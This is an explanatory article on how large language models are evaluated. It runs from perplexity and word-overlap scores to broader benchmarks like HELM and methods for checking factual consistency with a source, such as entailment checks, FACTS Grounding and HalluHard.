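# Evaluating large language models beyond conventional language metrics: factual consistency, reasoning, alignment and dependability

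## What perplexity and word-overlap scores measure, and what they miss

For decades, researchers relied on two kinds of score to evaluate language models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Word-overlap scores, the best known being BLEU and ROUGE, measure how closely a model's output resembles a text that a person wrote. Because both compare text with text, they don't measure whether a sentence is true. As people began to use large language models to answer medical questions and write software, evaluators added tests of whether output agrees with a source or with the facts, whether the reasoning behind it is sound, and whether the system consistently behaves as its users and developers intend.

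A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, given everything before it. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. A reference answer is a response prepared in advance for comparison with the model's output. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out some working before its final answer. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

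### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, an evaluator takes an existing text of N tokens and records the probability p that the model gave to each token when it had only the earlier ones to go on. The formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386. These average 1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. A fair die with k faces has a perplexity of k, so the model's uncertainty was slightly less than that of rolling a three-sided die. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1, which a model reaches when it gives every token a probability of 1.

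Evaluators use perplexity in two ways. They can compare models on the same text, such as a set of articles kept out of the training data, to see which predicts it best. They can also use one model to score different outputs, treating low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing.

Neither perplexity nor word overlap measures whether a statement is true. Suppose a clinical trial found no increase in deaths, and a chatbot reports that "The trial found an increase in deaths". Each word commonly follows the ones before it, so a model trained on many medical abstracts would give the sentence a low perplexity whatever the trial found. Perplexity is also an unreliable sign of good writing. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) lists the perplexities of a few generated passages under OLMo2-13B, an openly available model. The two lowest scores went to a passage made of repetitions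 and a very simple one, and the highest went to a well-formed sentence in which the word "carrot" modified "sound". So few passages prove little in general, but the pattern follows from the formula, which gives predictable text a lower perplexity.

Averaging can also hide a poor prediction of one decisive token among hundreds of easy ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 999 tokens in a text and 0.01 to the one token that determines the text's meaning. The perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.010 if the model had assigned 0.99 to all 1,000 tokens.

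*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this weakness mathematically for a task in which the model must repeat a string of 0s and 1s exactly. The proof covers a wide class of Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token. If such a model copies some endless pattern with complete certainty at every length, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity on them shrinks towards zero, the value for perfect prediction. The researchers also compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s that end in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability that the model would write the final 1 collapsed, yet the perplexities of the two strings converged. This happened in a small Transformer that they trained for the purpose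 and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The same authors found a fault that has nothing to do with long texts. Perplexity mixes how often a model is right with how sure it is. In a yes-or-no task where the model answers with the same confidence c every time and is right in a share a of cases, the formula reduces to:

log perplexity = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

Choosing a model by perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has a perplexity of about 1.65. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a higher, and therefore worse, perplexity of about 2.01. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first model. This penalty for overconfidence is defensible, since a system that is 99% sure and wrong in 15 cases out of 100 misleads people, but it means that a lower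 perplexity is not a reliable sign of more right answers. Veličković and colleagues tracked a model through its training and found that perplexity led to such bad choices mainly where the test data differed from the training data.

Perplexity scores published by different developers are not directly comparable. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against direct comparison between models or across datasets because the scores depend heavily on each model's training data. Models also split text into tokens differently, and a model with smaller tokens makes more predictions for the same sentence, each of which is easier.

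### Word overlap with a reference

When someone has written a reference answer, an evaluator can measure how much the output's wording overlaps with it. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, it calculates precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can match only once. Without this limit, called clipping, an output of "deaths deaths deaths" would get a perfect share for single words against any reference that contained the word. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares.

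Precision alone would favour systems that write very little. The two-word output "The trial" has perfect precision against a seven-word reference that begins with those words. BLEU therefore multiplies its precision score by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference's length r. For "The trial", the penalty is exp(1 − 7/2), or about 0.08.

ROUGE, which researchers use mostly for summaries, instead measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. "The trial" contains two of the reference's seven words. The ROUGE-L variant uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Exact match is stricter than either, giving one point if the output equals the reference, usually after capitals and punctuation are standardized, and zero otherwise. It is still widely used and suits answers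 such as dates and numbers, but if the reference is "12", it marks "twelve" wrong unless the scoring rules treat the two as equal.

Suppose a metric scores two outputs against the reference "The trial found no increase in deaths". The first, "The trial found an increase in deaths", is false, and the second, "Mortality did not rise", is true.

| Measure | "The trial found an increase in deaths" (false) | "Mortality did not rise" (true) |
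|---|---|---|
| Single words matched (precision) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Word pairs matched (precision) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Runs of three matched (precision) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Runs of four matched (precision) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Reference words recovered (ROUGE-1) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Longest shared series (ROUGE-L) | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

BLEU limited to single words and pairs gives the false sentence √(6/7 × 4/6), or about 0.76, and the true one zero. The full version multiplies the shares for runs of one to four words, so both sentences would score zero if scored alone, because neither has a matching run of four. In practice, evaluators pool the counts over a whole test set or smooth away the zeros, and the matches in the false sentence then raise the total. This happens because a single short word carries the negation, and BLEU gives it the same weight as "the".

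Adding more reference answers helps a little. If one of them read "Mortality did not rise", the true output would get full marks, but nobody can write down every acceptable wording. Extra references also let more bad outputs score well, because an output can draw its matches from several references at once. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn worked through a case with four references and an output of 18 words and punctuation marks, in which 10 pairs of adjacent words had a match. Cutting that output wherever a pair has no match and shuffling the pieces loses no matches, so at least (18 − 10)! = 40,320 orderings get about the same score, including an ungrammatical one that begins "which will he was".

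Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to give credit for synonyms, which word-overlap scores miss. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning. BERTScore matches words by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. A language model called BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the sentence around it. BERTScore then pairs each token in the output with the closest token in the reference, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors as the measure of similarity. The average similarity over the output's tokens is the precision. Pairing each reference token with the closest output token and averaging in the same way gives the recall, and the final score, F1,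 combines the two.

That should narrow the gap for "Mortality did not rise". It helps much less with the false sentence, because six of its seven words still match words in the reference exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested a related weakness with 667 sentences from a dataset built by swapping words, so that "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each method scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where guessing yields 0.5. BLEU reached 0.527, ROUGE-L 0.536 and BERTScore 0.685. A classifier trained on examples of these swaps reached 0.831.

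### How well the scores agree with people

These metrics do not always rank systems as human judges would, although that has been the usual defence of them. The classic evidence comes from machine translation systems that long predate today's chatbots. In 2005 the American standards institute NIST compared Arabic-to-English systems by both BLEU and human ratings, and the system that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

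Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted seven entries from that exercise. BLEU scores accounted for 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much meaning each translation preserved (R² = 0.14). With one outlying entry removed, they accounted for 87%. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, whereas the other six came from statistical systems of one type, trained on the same data. One sentence in the outlying entry had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and judges gave the translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning. A garbled version from another entry, with about as many matching n-grams, got 3 and 2.

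The 2019 trials of BERTScore show that older metrics were weakest at scoring single sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 149 translation systems. When they averaged scores over a whole test set, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings for both Czech-to-English and German-to-English, which left BERTScore little room to improve. (For Turkish-to-English, with only five systems, BERTScore did worse than BLEU, at 0.50 against 0.66.) For single sentences, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking as people's and 0 means no relation, BLEU scored 0.23 for Czech and 0.42 for German, against 0.40 and 0.55 for BERTScore. The sentence-level figures are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot a question and gets one answer, and even BERTScore's are modest.

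Translation specialists have largely stopped relying on word-overlap scores. The 2022 results paper from the metrics competition at WMT, the field's main annual conference, has "Stop using BLEU" in its title (cited in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, 2026). It favours neural metrics, many of which learn from human ratings. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), two such metrics, MetricX and COMET, agreed best with human rankings, while BLEU's agreement was close to random from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately good from Esperanto into Spanish.

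The advantage shrinks for languages that the underlying models handle poorly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three chatbots in two West African languages. For Fongbe, human ratings ranged from 1.03 to 2.20, but BERTScore gave all three systems between 0.83 and 0.88. Overlap scores also disagreed with human raters on Hausa, where people rated GPT-4o best, BLEU put it second, and chrF++, which compares runs of characters as well as words, put it last. With only three systems per language, these results are anecdotal. Language models can also grade translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large ones did well at ranking whole systems, but baseline metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual segments.

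### Where the old scores still earn their keep

Perplexity is still the natural measure to track during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Training minimizes its logarithm, so developers can compute it with little extra work and without reference answers or judges. If they keep the held-out text and tokenization the same, they also avoid the problems of comparing unrelated models. Engineers can tell from a sudden rise in perplexity that something has gone wrong with the run.

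Callison-Burch and colleagues gave advice on using BLEU that still holds. They recommended it for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning a system's settings until a better metric is available. They advised against using it to compare systems of very different design or to detect improvements in aspects of translation that it models badly. Overlap scores also help where newer metrics are unreliable. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of WMT's 2025 translation competition used the overlap score chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because the other automatic metrics agreed poorly with one another on those languages.

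Fast scoring is very useful in everyday engineering. On one graphics card of the time, Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore, and a standard BLEU program took 5.4 seconds. At that speed, a team can rerun the same test set after every change to a prompt or to software, which engineers call a regression test. A sharp fall in overlap with last week's outputs is a good reason to read the new ones, though it does not show that they are worse.

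## How surveys describe the widening of evaluation

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) tried to replace the single score with several. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, they ran 30 prominent models on a shared set of tasks and scored accuracy and six other properties. Their benchmark, HELM, appears in most later surveys of the field, which instead collect and classify tests that other people built.

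### HELM and its seven scores

HELM consists of scenarios, each combining a task, a domain and a language, such as summarizing news in English. For each of 16 core scenarios, Liang and colleagues tried to measure seven properties. Accuracy is the share of right answers or its nearest equivalent for the task. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness and fairness are the model's worst accuracy across several altered versions of the text, such as versions with typos for robustness or in a different dialect for fairness. The other three properties are bias, toxicity (hateful or offensive output) and efficiency.

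"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of seven properties and 16 scenarios. Most earlier benchmarks scored only accuracy and left properties such as toxicity to separate datasets, so they could not show trade-offs between accuracy and other properties on the same task. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the inputs were altered.

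Accuracy, robustness and fairness rose and fell together across all scenarios, partly because all three are defined as accuracy scores. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so accuracy did not indicate whether a model's confidence could be trusted. Liang and colleagues also compared how well models predicted tweets in two dialects. They used bits per byte, a measure related to perplexity that divides by the length of the text in bytes rather than in tokens, which vary in length. OPT, a model from Meta, was the best of the 30 on African American English, but it still needed 2.114 bits per byte, about 40% more than the 1.506 it needed for White English.

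HELM also made models easier to compare. Before it, developers and outside researchers had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. It used the same prompts for every model because details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%, although some models might do better with different prompts. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees and about 19,500 GPU hours.

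Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only English, had no metrics for trustworthiness and knew little about contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The models they ranked are long obsolete, but the practice of scoring several properties on the same task has lasted.

### What, where and how

The first general surveys followed in 2023, as the number of tests grew. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) arranged the literature by what to evaluate (the tasks), where (the datasets and benchmarks) and how (the procedure). It also collected cases in which models succeeded or failed. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) divided the field into knowledge and capability, alignment, and safety, and added chapters on specialised domains and evaluation platforms. It treats good conduct as something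 to test separately from knowledge, since a model that knows a lot about chemistry can still help a user poison someone.

*LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that "how" had received the least attention of the three questions. Its experiment compared scoring methods and several kinds of grader: people working on site, paid crowdworkers, members of the public and GPT-4. The 2,186 human participants produced 243,337 judgments, and the automatic graders produced another 57,511. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) broke the procedure into stages: choosing benchmarks and models, generating responses and scoring them. This helps locate faults, because a mistake at any stage makes the final score unreliable. For example, if one of the chosen models has already seen the questions, the comparison is invalid even if the responses are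 scored carefully.

### Two shifts and a long list of complaints

In *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe two changes in how researchers work, one of which is a shift from testing tasks to testing capabilities. Older benchmarks tested a defined job, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A chatbot accepts any request, so each prompt is in effect its own task, and evaluators have turned to the capabilities behind the answers. Cao and colleagues name five: knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, understanding images and other media, and safety. Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly. A wrong answer to a math word problem may come from bad arithmetic, a misread sentence or a missing fact, and Cao and colleagues accept that their five capabilities overlap in most real tests.

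The other change is from manual to automated evaluation. Models now write many of the test questions and grade many of the answers, because people are too slow and expensive. Cao and colleagues illustrate the pace of progress with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which accuracy rose from 74% to 95% within two years. But if a model writes the questions, its own ability limits how hard they can be while still having reliable answers, and checking them may require a stronger model, which then needs testing too.

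Cao and colleagues trace both changes to one contradiction, which they call the "evaluation generalization issue". Models improve as developers add data and computing power, but a test set stays finite, so it covers a shrinking share of what models can do. They describe model ability as growing "seemingly without limit", but for their argument it is enough that models master tests faster than people can write good ones.

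The remedies proposed by Cao and colleagues are at an early stage. Evaluators could forecast a large model's results from those of smaller ones, or choose each question based on earlier answers, as some school examinations do. They could also examine a model's written reasoning for signs of weakness, though Cao and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which such reasoning often left out part of what had led to the answer. A fourth idea, the Model Utilization Index, measures how much of a model's internal machinery is active during a task. Achieving the same results with less activity is treated as a sign of greater ability. Several of the survey's authors invented this index. It requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed commercial systems, and they acknowledge that the methods for reading those internals are imperfect.

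Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and made three main criticisms: contamination inflates scores, bias towards some languages and cultures makes comparisons unfair, and few tests examine how a model reaches an answer or how it behaves in an environment that changes as it acts.

Results from Xtreme, a benchmark in 40 languages, support the complaint about language. Models trained on English tasks scored much lower in languages with richer word forms. Contamination is harder to judge from scores alone, since the rise on GSM8K could reflect better arithmetic, leaked answers or both. One defence is to keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new programming-contest problems and records their release dates, so that evaluators can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. However, the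 training data can contain answers to questions about later events. Cao and colleagues give the example of a film that opens after the cutoff, when its publicity campaign has already put the plot and cast into the training data.

### Where truthfulness, robustness and safety belong

The surveys agree fairly well on what is missing but much less on how to divide up what exists.

| Source | Truthfulness | Robustness | Safety |
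|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Accuracy, plus extra tests of world knowledge | A score to take on every core scenario | Bias and toxicity scores, plus extra tests such as disinformation |
| Cao and colleagues | Under knowledge, and again where knowledge meets safety | Under safety, as resistance to attack | One of five capabilities |
| Ni and colleagues | Knowledge under general capabilities, hallucination under "Risk & Reliability" | Under "Risk & Reliability" | Under "Risk & Reliability" |
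| Wang and colleagues | Split between "IQ" and "EQ" | Attack tests under "EQ" | Mostly under "EQ" |

The last row comes from *Beyond Benchmark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which sorts tests by analogy with human intelligence. It places two tests of whether a model's answers are true in different categories. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, falls under general intelligence, while SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI, falls under alignment, with the label "Safety".

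One reason for the disagreement is that the papers use different principles of classification. Liang and colleagues use a grid, in which any property can apply to any task. Cao and colleagues sort tests by the ability they draw on, Ni and colleagues by their purpose, and Wang and colleagues by the stage of training that supposedly produces the ability. In all of these schemes except the grid, a test that concerns two things has to go in one category or appear twice. TruthfulQA is awkward to place in any of them. A model might repeat the same myth because it lacks the correct fact, which looks like a failure of knowledge, or because it has learned to imitate what people usually write, which looks more like a failure of honesty.

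The same terms also mean different things in different papers. Liang and colleagues call a model robust if it copes with typos, while Cao and colleagues, who discuss robustness under safety, mean resistance to prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. A model could easily pass one test and fail the other. The meaning of "safety" varies just as much. Ni and colleagues treat hallucination as a separate topic from safety, while Wang and colleagues use "safety" for a factual quiz. Counts of "safety benchmarks" from two surveys are therefore not comparable, and anyone choosing a test should look at its questions and scoring rule before its category.

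### Do models have an IQ and an EQ?

Wang and colleagues propose three "quotients" and tie each to a stage of training. IQ, or general intelligence, comes from pretraining on large amounts of text. PQ, or professional expertise, comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. EQ, which they equate with alignment, comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. They add a "value quotient" for effects such as return on investment and carbon footprint, which depend on both the model and how an organisation uses it.

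The analogy has some merit as a reminder that knowing things, doing a job well and behaving acceptably are different, but it is a weak account of measurement. A human IQ score places someone relative to other people of the same age, with the average set at 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Language models have no such reference population. Wang and colleagues use IQ as a heading for 64 benchmarks and leave combining scores into a composite to future work.

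The link to training stages fails too. The scheme places reasoning under IQ and so ties it to pretraining, but Wang and colleagues cite a paper on the model DeepSeek-R1 whose title includes "Incentivizing reasoning capability in LLMs via reinforcement learning". HELM's results are also hard to fit into the scheme. The model with the best accuracy, robustness and fairness was one that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and a similarly trained model from Anthropic ranked in the top three on all three measures, although it was less than a tenth of the size of TNLG v2. These were nearly the only models of their kind in the comparison, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that later training brings broad gains as well as professional skills. Wang and colleagues themselves have trouble keeping the quotients separate, since they introduce IFEval, a test of following instructions,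 as a measure of PQ and later list it under EQ.

EQ is the most misleading label. In people, emotional intelligence means recognizing, understanding and managing feelings. Wang and colleagues list 37 tests under EQ, but label 22 of them as safety, seven as bias and only one as emotion. In that one, EQ-Bench, a model reads a dialogue and predicts how intensely the characters feel various emotions. Most of the others check whether a model refuses dangerous requests or avoids slurs and stereotypes. A high EQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model would comfort the bereaved well.

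### Using a survey as evidence

A literature survey can establish a breakdown like that of the 37 tests, which shows what researchers have chosen to build, and therefore where they have built little, provided that the authors selected the tests fairly. Wang and colleagues call their lists "typical" and Ni and colleagues call theirs "representative", so the exact proportions depend on their judgment.

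Establishing whether a test works requires examining its questions, checking its grading and comparing its scores with the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Citation counts are a poor substitute for these checks. GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks from 2018, has the most citations (8,607) in Ni and colleagues' table of language benchmarks, although models soon passed the human score on it. The catalogues also contain mistakes. The same table lists HELM as multilingual and gives its size as 17,431,479, but in HELM, Liang and colleagues tested only English, and that figure is the total number of queries they sent to all 30 models.

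Surveys are an even worse guide to what current models can do. In April 2025, Cao and colleagues reported that the best reasoning models scored around 3% on FrontierMath, a collection of problems by expert mathematicians that they called the hardest mathematics dataset. That result came from models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and doesn't show how newer models would do.

### Narrower surveys in 2026

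Some authors are still drawing up general classifications, but two surveys from the autumn of 2026 address narrower, more practical problems. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) covers benchmark compression, which means finding a small set of questions whose results predict the score on the full test. Compression is appealing because full evaluations can be very large. HELM's, for example, used 12 billion tokens. An early example of a smaller benchmark is the 24-task version of BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. However, questions chosen because they separated older models may not separate new ones with different strengths. Many compression methods borrow item response theory from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The survey cites a 2026 paper whose title raises the question of whether evaluators can trust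 that theory for AI.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) covers study design before benchmarks. Its opening questions, which would suit a trial of any medical product, are what the researchers want to find out, what they should accept as the correct answer, and whether they have enough cases to detect a difference. Evaluators often skip the last question. Wang and colleagues criticize most benchmarks for reporting a single score without a confidence interval, the range of values that the data reasonably allow. If a model scores 80% on 500 independent questions, its 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer a rival that scored 82%.

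## Factual consistency with a source text

The surveys put tests of truthfulness under different headings partly because a test can compare an output with a source text or with the world. Factual consistency, which many papers call faithfulness or groundedness, is agreement between an output and a given source text, whether or not that text is true. Factuality is agreement between an output and the world. Consistency is the main concern when a lawyer asks a model to summarize a contract, or when a company's chatbot answers questions from the staff handbook.

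Suppose a hospital newsletter describes a drug trial and misprints the daily dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. One summary correctly adds that regulators have since approved the drug. The newsletter doesn't mention the approval, so the addition is factual but inconsistent with the source. Another summary repeats the 50 mg dose, which is false but consistent with the source.

Which of these is worse depends on the job. Someone summarizing a witness statement should keep the witness's mistakes, because correcting them would falsify the record. But in a leaflet for patients, repeating the misprint could kill someone. The true addition can also cause problems, because readers will assume it came from the newsletter, and a checker who has only the newsletter can't tell it from an invention.

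Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD* that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to keep to its source. A model that adds a true fact fails the test without making anything up, so the tests "may not cleanly measure hallucination propensity". This is a fair objection for researchers studying why models invent things, but it matters less to a law firm choosing a summarizer, which needs the model to keep to the document regardless of why it strays.

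Definitions of hallucination vary so much that some published rates cannot be compared. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* separates conflicts with real-world facts from "faithful hallucinations", which include formatting errors and failures to follow instructions as well as contradictions of the input. Some papers also use "factual consistency" to mean that a model gives the same facts to different people, such as the same dose to a nurse and a patient, whether or not those facts match a source text.

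### Checking claims by entailment

The most common way to score consistency relies on entailment. A source entails a claim if someone who read and accepted the source would conclude that the claim is true. Long before chatbots existed, researchers had trained models to recognize entailment between pairs of sentences, a task called natural language inference. These models choose among three labels: the source entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

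The evaluator first splits the output into claims that can be checked separately. "The trial enrolled 400 patients in Lyon and found no increase in deaths" contains three claims, about the number of patients, the place and the result. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "found no increase in deaths" becomes "the trial found no increase in deaths". An entailment model then compares each claim with the source. Under a strict rule, a claim passes only if the source entails it, so a claim that the source neither entails nor contradicts fails. Finally, the evaluator combines the results, either as the share of claims that the source supports or as a pass or fail for the whole output.

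Early entailment models did badly on whole documents because they had learned from pairs of single sentences. SummaC, a method that Laban and colleagues published in 2022, got round this by comparing every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source. In its simpler version, each summary sentence keeps its best score, and the average of those scores is the result. Suppose the source has three sentences and the summary has two:

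| | Source sentence 1 | Source sentence 2 | Source sentence 3 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The summary scores (0.97 + 0.10) / 2, or about 0.54. As with perplexity, a reader can't tell from the average that one sentence has good support and the other has almost none.

### Checking by questions and answers

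Another approach checks a summary by generating questions from it. A program picks a detail from the summary, such as "400", and writes a question that the detail answers, such as "How many patients did the trial enroll?" A second model then answers the question using only the source. The evaluator counts the detail as supported if the second model also answers "400", and as unsupported if it gives a different answer, such as "40", or finds none.

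Unlike an entailment score for a long sentence, this method shows exactly which detail is wrong. But it can fail at more steps. The program may write a bad question, or the second model may misread the source. Comparing the answers by exact match is also too strict, so some versions use an entailment model instead.

Honovich and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in TRUE, a benchmark published in 2022. They took 11 existing datasets in which people had labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent, converted the labels to a common yes-or-no form, and tested how well each method classified individual texts. Large entailment models and question-based methods both did well and tended to catch different errors, so combining them improved the results. Today an evaluator is more likely to give a large language model the document and the claim and ask whether the document supports the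 claim, which is still a test of entailment.

### What these checks get wrong

Some claims follow from a source only when a reader combines two passages. Suppose that, according to page 2 of a report, the Lyon site recruited only people over 65 and, according to page 9, every patient who died was at the Lyon site. It follows that every patient who died was over 65. SummaC would probably give that claim a low score because no single sentence supports it. A modern model that reads the whole report can make the connection, but evaluators often have to select passages from long documents first, and they may leave out one of the two pages.

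Numbers are hard to check because a small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. A model that scores text by similarity may rate "400 patients" and "4,000 patients" as close. Different wording can also express the same fact. If 12 of 400 patients died, a summary that gives the death rate as 3% is correct, but checking it requires division. A rise from 2% to 3% can be accurately described as an increase of one percentage point or of 50%. A summary that reports a rise of 1% is wrong, even though all its words may appear in the source.

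Omissions are the most serious gap, because an entailment check tests only what the output contains. Suppose the newsletter reports that a drug halved the number of headaches in a trial of eight people, two of whom dropped out with liver damage. The summary "The drug halved the number of headaches in a trial" is fully supported but badly misleading. An evaluator can reverse the quiz by writing questions from the source and trying to answer them from the summary, which would expose the missing liver damage. This would also flag trivial details that a good summary should leave out, so someone still has to decide which omissions matter.

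### FACTS Grounding

In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google's AI laboratory, a model must write a detailed answer to a request using only a long document it is given. According to its page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, the benchmark has 1,719 examples with documents of up to 32,000 tokens.

Google DeepMind (2024) scores each answer in two phases. Language-model graders first disqualify answers that don't sufficiently address the request. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by copying one sentence from the document. This phase also catches the most obvious omissions, though an answer could still pass while leaving out an important warning. The graders then judge whether the document supports everything in the answer. Google DeepMind used three graders from competing companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in case each favoured answers from related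 models.

In the second phase, a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so a model's score can be much lower than the percentage of its claims that are supported. For example, if each answer contains 20 claims and each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, only about 67% of answers will pass (0.98²⁰).

On what appears to be the first version of the test, LLM Stats ranks a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 87.8%, followed by two smaller Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% and Flash-Lite at 84.1%. The second version is part of a larger suite, and newer models score lower on it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives December 2025 scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two versions are different tests, so the lower scores don't mean that models got worse at reading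 documents. If the second version is about as large as the first, each score has a margin of error of roughly two points either way, so the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mean much.

Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, also points out that Google built the suite and that a Google model leads it. Google kept some of the questions private and accepts models from other companies, which helps, but Hacks/Hackers would still like researchers with no ties to AI companies to repeat the work. The document-based part gives little sign of favouritism, since Gemini 3 Pro was level with GPT-5 there. Gemini's lead came from other parts of the suite. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5 55.8% when recalling facts from memory, and 83.8% and 77.7% when using a search engine.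 The two models were thus equally good at keeping to a document but about 20 points apart at recalling facts, which is a good reason to measure consistency and factuality separately.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a simpler test. It asks each model to summarize every article in a private set. A detection model called HHEM then compares each summary with its article and produces a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and its leaderboard ranks models by how often this happens.

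The method is inexpensive to run and applies the same test to every model, so Vectara can add new models quickly. But the cutoff is crude, because a summary scoring 0.49 counts as a hallucination while one scoring 0.51 doesn't. A summary with one invented detail also counts the same as one with ten. The test favors models that copy whole sentences from the article, which avoids invented details but does little to summarize it. Vectara has since replaced its original articles with a new set, so rates from the old and new leaderboards aren't comparable.

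The ranking can only be as good as HHEM. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe work at Vectara itself to address the limitations of current detectors. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching relevant documents and giving them to a model along with the question.) They developed FaithJudge, a model grader that is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people before it judges a new output. They also note that models still often add unsupported information or contradict the text even when given the relevant documents.

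### HalluHard: does the cited source support the claim?

In the tests described so far, the evaluator supplies the source. But someone who asks a chatbot about case law usually doesn't provide one, so the chatbot chooses and cites its own sources. HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tests whether those sources support the chatbot's claims.

It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. Half of the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half concern obscure papers with 5 to 30. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Each question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite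 a source for every factual claim.

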